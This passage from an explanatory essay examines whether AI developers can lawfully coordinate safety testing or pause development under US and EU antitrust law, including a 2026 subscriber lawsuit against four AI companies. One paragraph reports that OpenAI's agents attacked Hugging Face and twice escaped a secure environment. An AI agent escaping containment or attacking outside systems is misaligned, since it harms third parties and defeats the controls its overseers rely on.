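Under the 2023 guidelines, the customers themselves must get at least €100 million of benefit, a quarter of the total. They plausibly would if the agreement covers popular assistants, because the users of those assistants are also hospital patients. If it covers only a specialist model sold to a few thousand software companies, those companies might avoid just €20 million of damage. The agreement would then fail unless they were willing to pay another €80 million to protect others. It would face much the same difficulty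 under the British guidance, which relaxes this requirement for agreements on climate change but not for those on cyberattacks.

So an agreement could fail the test even though it would make Europeans as a whole €300 million better off. This is a serious defect for anyone who wants the test to protect outsiders. But the test exists partly to stop companies from making their customers pay, without voters' approval, for whatever public benefits the companies consider worthwhile.

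The developers would also have to show that they needed an agreement. If the AI Act already required the safeguard, each could obey the law without one. They would have a better argument if the act left the safeguard optional and any developer that adopted it alone would lose customers. They might also argue that a common standard would protect people sooner than new legislation.

The figures would be much harder to defend than those for washing machines. Nobody can reliably estimate the monetary value of a slightly lower chance of a cyberattack, and the developers would hold most of the test results. They could make their case more credible by giving the results to an independent body, as the appliance makers did with their reports, and by ending the agreement after a fixed period unless the benefits had appeared.

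### A warning about a boiler part

Companies can use even a good safety standard against a competitor. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers publishes a safety code for boilers that most states have written into law. One rule covers devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water gets too low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades when a smaller firm, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer in 1971 with a device that used a time delay.

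A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a question to the society about time delays, and the chairman then prepared the official answer, which suggested that devices with time delays might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the answer to customers, and Hydrolevel lost business and eventually closed. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable because the two men had used the authority it gave them, even though its leaders had not approved the scheme.

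A Belgian case shows that the rules for getting a safety label can exclude competitors. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 December 1981* (1982) describes a 1978 agreement between water companies and appliance makers that washing machines and dishwashers sold in Belgium must carry a label certifying that they could not contaminate the public water supply. Only manufacturers and official importers could get the label, so independent traders who imported the same machines from other countries could not. The Commission ruled against the agreement, and the European Court of Justice largely upheld its decision.

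An AI standards body could make both mistakes. Suppose Alder's head of security chairs its testing committee, and a start-up called Cedar enters the market with a cheaper coding model. Cedar could lose every hospital contract if the committee wrote in a letter that Cedar's safeguards "may not be adequate", whether or not anyone had tested the model. Cedar might also be unable to get certified if only members could submit models.

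The body could reduce these risks by publishing its criteria, accepting any developer's model for the same fee, and letting a developer answer criticism before it reaches customers. Alder's engineers may know the most about testing coding models, so excluding them would probably make the standard worse. They could help write the tests, but people with no financial interest in the result should decide whether Cedar passes.

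## Would an agreement to slow AI development be lawful?

Rival developers can write a safety test together at little legal risk, as long as the process is fair. Agreeing to stop work when a model fails the test is far riskier, because American courts usually condemn agreements to develop or sell less, whatever the reason. Four subscribers have sued the leading AI companies over a slowdown that the companies' leaders discussed in public.

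### Pausing after a failed test

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that developers slow down only when tests find a danger. Felstead sets out the five steps of their scheme. Suppose Alder's newest model can break into hospital networks without human help:

1. An evaluator tests Alder's model for dangerous capabilities, and the model fails.
2. Alder stops training the model. It also stops developing and releasing similar models, and publishes no related research.
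3. Birch learns of the failure and stops work on its own similar models.
4. The developers study the capability and add safeguards.
5. They resume work once certain safety thresholds are reached.

The third step causes the legal trouble, because Birch stops work on a model that hasn't failed anything. But without that step, Alder would lose customers to Birch while fixing the problem.

Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the legal risk depends on how firmly the developers commit themselves. The risk is lowest if each developer decides alone whether to pause, with only public pressure to push it, because section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. But public pressure has a poor record. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking all labs to pause training runs for six months, and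 no lab paused.

The risk is highest if the developers sign a pact with each other to report failures and to pause. Felstead warns that a court could see this as a "naked" output restriction, one that only limits supply, and find it illegal per se.

In a third version, Alder and Birch sign separate contracts with the same auditor. Each promises to pause if either company's model fails. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a pact, particularly if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective. But separate contracts don't rule out a conspiracy. Hovenkamp, in *algorithmic price fixing*, describes "hub and spoke" cartels, in which a manager makes a deal with each member individually. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court found a conspiracy among toymakers that had each agreed with the retailer to limit what they sold to warehouse clubs, on the understanding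 that their competitors would do the same. Alder would probably sign the auditor's contract only on the understanding that Birch would sign one too.

A contract that made Alder pause only for its own failures would carry much less antitrust risk. The auditor could still warn Birch, and Birch could decide for itself what to do. But Birch could then use the pause to overtake Alder.

Felstead also raises the possibility of treating the auditor as a standards organisation, since federal law guarantees that such bodies are judged under the rule of reason. This would help the auditor more than the developers, because the guarantee does not cover the companies that take part.

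All of these problems disappear if a law requires the pause, for the reason the Supreme Court gave in the Berkeley rent case.

### A credible pause is easy to prove

Anthropic has written that it would expect to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. According to Felstead, Anthropic thinks a pause would require several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. The labs would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

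Suppose Alder and Birch follow this advice. Their contract defines what counts as a failed test, lets inspectors check how much electricity each company's data centers use, and imposes a $200 million penalty for secret training. Birch can now trust Alder to stop. But a customer who sues needs little more than the contract to prove who agreed, what they agreed to and how they enforced it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that cartels have to detect members who secretly cut prices, so an antitrust lawyer would recognise the inspections and penalties as methods of cartel enforcement.

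The companies could instead sign no contract and simply watch each other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's models, two selfish companies sometimes hold back this way because each can see what the other is doing. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, and it is legal as long as the companies haven't reached an understanding. If they exchanged private progress reports to keep track of each other, a court might infer that they had. Publishing the reports would be legally safer, but foreign developers would also learn how far ahead the leaders were.

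Even a promise that sounds unilateral can turn into an agreement. OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and to assist it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead points out that the rival would presumably have to consent to the assistance. The two companies would then have agreed that one of them would stop competing.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

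On 18 September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their competing products, in violation of section 1.

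Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. It relies on executives' public statements and press reports, and says the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The main events took four days:

- *12 September.* Amodei published his essay calling for coordination, which the plaintiffs treat as the offer. Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him the same day, which they treat as acceptance.
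- *14 September.* Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or new laws.
- *15 September.* Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun some weeks earlier.

The plaintiffs trace the coordination to July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that carrying on without one shows intent.

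The plaintiffs allege that subscriptions will be worth less because the models will improve more slowly. They want triple damages, an injunction and a jury trial. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, and they don't claim that the companies invented the danger. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argues that leaving AI safety to private deals between profit-seeking companies is dangerous.

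The four companies did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. No formal answer or ruling had attracted wide coverage by early December, so any account of their defences is a prediction.

### Did the companies agree to anything?

The plaintiffs first have to survive a motion to dismiss. The leading case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone and internet customers alleged that regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories. One chief executive had said publicly that entering a neighbour's market might make quick money but wouldn't be right. The Supreme Court still threw the case out, because each company had good reasons of its own to stay in its own territory. Plaintiffs have to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone isn't enough.

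The AI subscribers have a better argument than the phone customers on this point. Developers have said for years that none of them can slow down alone without falling behind. If they all slowed down, an agreement would be a natural explanation. So the race dynamic, which is the main reason for letting developers cooperate, also makes it easier to accuse them of conspiring.

The subscribers can also cite *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). A cinema operator sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded that they impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The distributors adopted important parts of the plan. The Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy because each distributor joined in knowing that the plan depended on the others. The subscribers can compare Amodei's essay to the letter.

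The companies' best reply is that the distributors changed their contracts, whereas the AI executives only endorsed an idea. The public exchange set no speed limit, start date or threshold, so it is hard to tell what would count as breaking the deal. Altman's statement also looks less damaging in full. Fortune quotes him as welcoming a federal framework for safety requirements and saying that OpenAI need not wait to "begin the work of providing this confidence", which could easily mean joint testing. Lehane's confirmation is also ambiguous, because companies can work together for weeks on security without discussing how fast to build models. It didn't mention SpaceXAI, so the case against that company is weaker.

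Each company can also point to its own reasons for caution, which can explain a decision to stop training without a conspiracy. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face before Amodei wrote his essay. According to a Fortune headline of 26 September, OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after agents had again escaped from a secure environment.

A lawsuit over airline baggage fees suggests how the AI subscribers' case could end. In 2008, AirTran's chief executive told investors that his airline was ready to charge for a first checked bag but would rather follow Delta, its largest competitor in Atlanta, than go first. Delta introduced a fee within weeks, and AirTran followed. A judge let the passengers' lawsuit go ahead in 2010 but ruled for the airlines in 2017 without a trial. The AI subscribers could also get past the first stage and then lose if the companies' internal messages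 show only discussions of testing. But those messages could instead reveal a shared timetable, which would make the public statements look much worse.

The FTC might not have to prove that anyone accepted Amodei's offer. It has used its separate power over unfair methods of competition against companies that only invited a rival to collude. In 2010 it settled such a case with U-Haul, based partly on remarks the chairman of U-Haul's parent company made on an investor call. Amodei could reply that people planning a cartel rarely ask the government for permission openly, as he did.

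### Per se illegal, or open to justification?

If the subscribers prove an agreement, the companies will want the court to apply the rule of reason, because they couldn't defend the agreement under the per se rule. The subscribers have good precedents for the per se rule. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court said that courts ordinarily apply it to output limits.

An agreement to make products worse can also count as price fixing. In 1961 a poor harvest made durum wheat scarce, and American macaroni makers agreed on a blend that was only half durum. A federal appeals court upheld the FTC's decision to treat this as price fixing, because the agreement kept the makers from bidding up the price of durum. Developers who agreed to train smaller models could similarly reduce their competition for scarce chips.

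The companies' best argument is that judges should use the per se rule only for restraints they know well, and no court has judged a pause that follows a failed safety test. The NCAA case partly supports them. The Court chose the rule of reason despite the output limit, because sports leagues can't exist without some agreed rules, but AI models can exist without a pause. Still, a pause that ended when the danger was fixed would look much less like a cartel than a general promise to go slower would.

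Even if a court applied the rule of reason, the developers might still lose, as the NCAA, the colleges' sports association, did when two universities sued it. After the engineers' case, developers could not simply argue that competition makes AI too dangerous. They would have to show that their agreement benefits competition, for instance by giving customers more reliable agents. The subscribers could answer that the developers could get the same benefit by sharing test results and letting each company decide when to release. That answer is strong if unreliable products are the only problem, but weaker if no company will test for long enough unless they all do. In that case, however, the developers would again be arguing that competition makes AI too dangerous.

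Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards monitored pauses because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on outsiders. That is possible, but a developer's lawyers couldn't safely rely on it. Under current precedents, a broad promise to slow down would probably be illegal per se. An audited pause that covered one dangerous capability and ended on a fixed date would have a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason instead, though it is uncertain whether it would survive that review.

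### Is asking for regulation protected?

Competitors can lobby together even if the law they want would hurt their rivals. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads did not violate the Sherman Act by running a publicity campaign for laws against truckers. *Pennington* (1965) extended the protection to lobbying of executive officials, and lawyers now call it the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine.

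The doctrine should cover much of what the AI companies did. Amodei asked the government for help in his essay, the July statement called on it to support an international effort, and companies may lobby jointly on a bill like S. 5105. According to Fortune, the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or for an antitrust exemption.

But the right to ask for a slowdown doesn't allow developers to start one together. In 1983 about a hundred lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that they could campaign for higher fees but that the boycott was illegal per se. Developers who jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would be in much the same position. A judge can also admit lobbying as evidence of what the companies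 intended, and so might admit the essay.

Encouragement to slow down from officials, even those in the White House, wouldn't protect the companies either. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought surplus gasoline to support its price argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not grant an immunity that Congress had not authorised.

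### What have subscribers lost?

The subscribers at least suffered the kind of injury an antitrust claim requires, because they buy directly from the companies and less innovation is a harm that antitrust law exists to prevent. A subscriber may therefore have a claim if competitors agree to add safety at the expense of speed, even though the hospital in the earlier examples has none if they agree to leave out a safeguard.

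The amount of damages would be hard to prove. Suppose the agreement delays an upgrade by six months, and a subscriber who pays $20 a month would have valued the upgrade at another $4 a month. She loses $24. If ten million subscribers lose the same amount, the total is $240 million, which the court would triple to $720 million.

The $4 and the six months are hard to check. The subscribers would have to show which model the companies would have released, and when, if they had never agreed. The subscribers sued only six days after Amodei's essay, which left little time for any delay, and OpenAI released a new model in November. The subscribers' losses also differ, because a programmer might pay a lot for a better model while someone who asks for recipes wouldn't notice it. To win damages as a class, they would need a method of measuring losses that works for all of them.

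A subscriber who has agreed to settle disputes by individual arbitration may also be unable to sue in court, because the company can ask the judge to enforce that agreement. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the Supreme Court enforced such a clause against merchants with antitrust claims, although proving a claim would have cost each merchant more than it could win.

An injunction is easier to get than damages, since the subscribers would need to show only a threatened loss. It is also the greater concern for those who fear a race, because a judge could order four companies not to coordinate their pace long before anyone knew whether the coordination had cost subscribers any money.

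### If Washington stays away

A promise from the Justice Department not to sue would bind only the Justice Department. According to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws, which Felstead quotes, businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits. State attorneys general can also sue on behalf of their residents, under federal or state law, and they don't have to follow federal policy. Plaintiffs generally have four years to bring a federal damages claim, so a pause that one administration welcomed could be challenged in court under the next.

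The rules on damages add to each company's risk. In the example, any one of the four could have to pay the entire $720 million, including the losses of its competitors' subscribers. If one settled for $20 million, the other three would still owe $700 million, and a company that paid it all could not make the others contribute. A cautious developer might therefore refuse to join even a pause it expected to defend successfully in court. Felstead similarly notes that a company's lawyers would have to consider the years of litigation.

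Some specialists think the developers exaggerate the problem. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. One of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted thought a standard-setting organisation might deal with safety concerns under current law. Both views are plausible for shared tests and warnings, but a developer would still take a legal risk by promising a competitor that it will stop development.

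The federal government may already be able to give companies antitrust protection for such an agreement. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, officials can sponsor voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow the agreement get a defence in antitrust suits. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. The Attorney General would have to find that no less anticompetitive agreement could achieve the same purpose, and it is unclear whether a pause in AI development would qualify. The president would also have to support using the power, and Fortune reports that Trump has rejected calls to regulate AI and described efforts to limit it as part of a "conspiracy".

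A ProMarket article argues that states can facilitate an AI slowdown without the federal government. A state can shield companies from federal antitrust law if it clearly authorises their conduct and actively supervises it. California officials would therefore need the power to review and reject the terms of an agreement between developers, and the state's approval alone would not be enough. In the case about wine prices, the state never reviewed the terms.

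### The same pact in Europe

European law would apply if the pact affected customers in Europe, even if the developers signed it in California. The law also covers "concerted practices", a looser category than agreements. The EU Court held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that a single meeting between competitors can be enough to establish a concerted practice. If the companies discussed their pace of development in the private talks that Lehane described, those talks would therefore matter more than the public essays.

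The European Commission would probably treat a joint slowdown as a restriction by object, as it did with the diesel cartel. The companies could still defend it under Article 101(3), whereas an American court applying the per se rule would not allow such a defense. But Article 101(3) requires that consumers receive a fair share of the benefits, which would be hard to show because most of the people a pause protects may not be the companies' customers.

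In *Wouters* (2002), the EU Court let the Dutch bar forbid partnerships between lawyers and accountants because the rule protected the proper practice of law. The Court said in *European Superleague* (2023) that this exception does not cover restrictions by object, so it probably wouldn't protect AI developers who agreed to a pause for safety reasons. European claimants can recover only their actual losses, so the Commission's fines would be a greater risk to developers there than private lawsuits.
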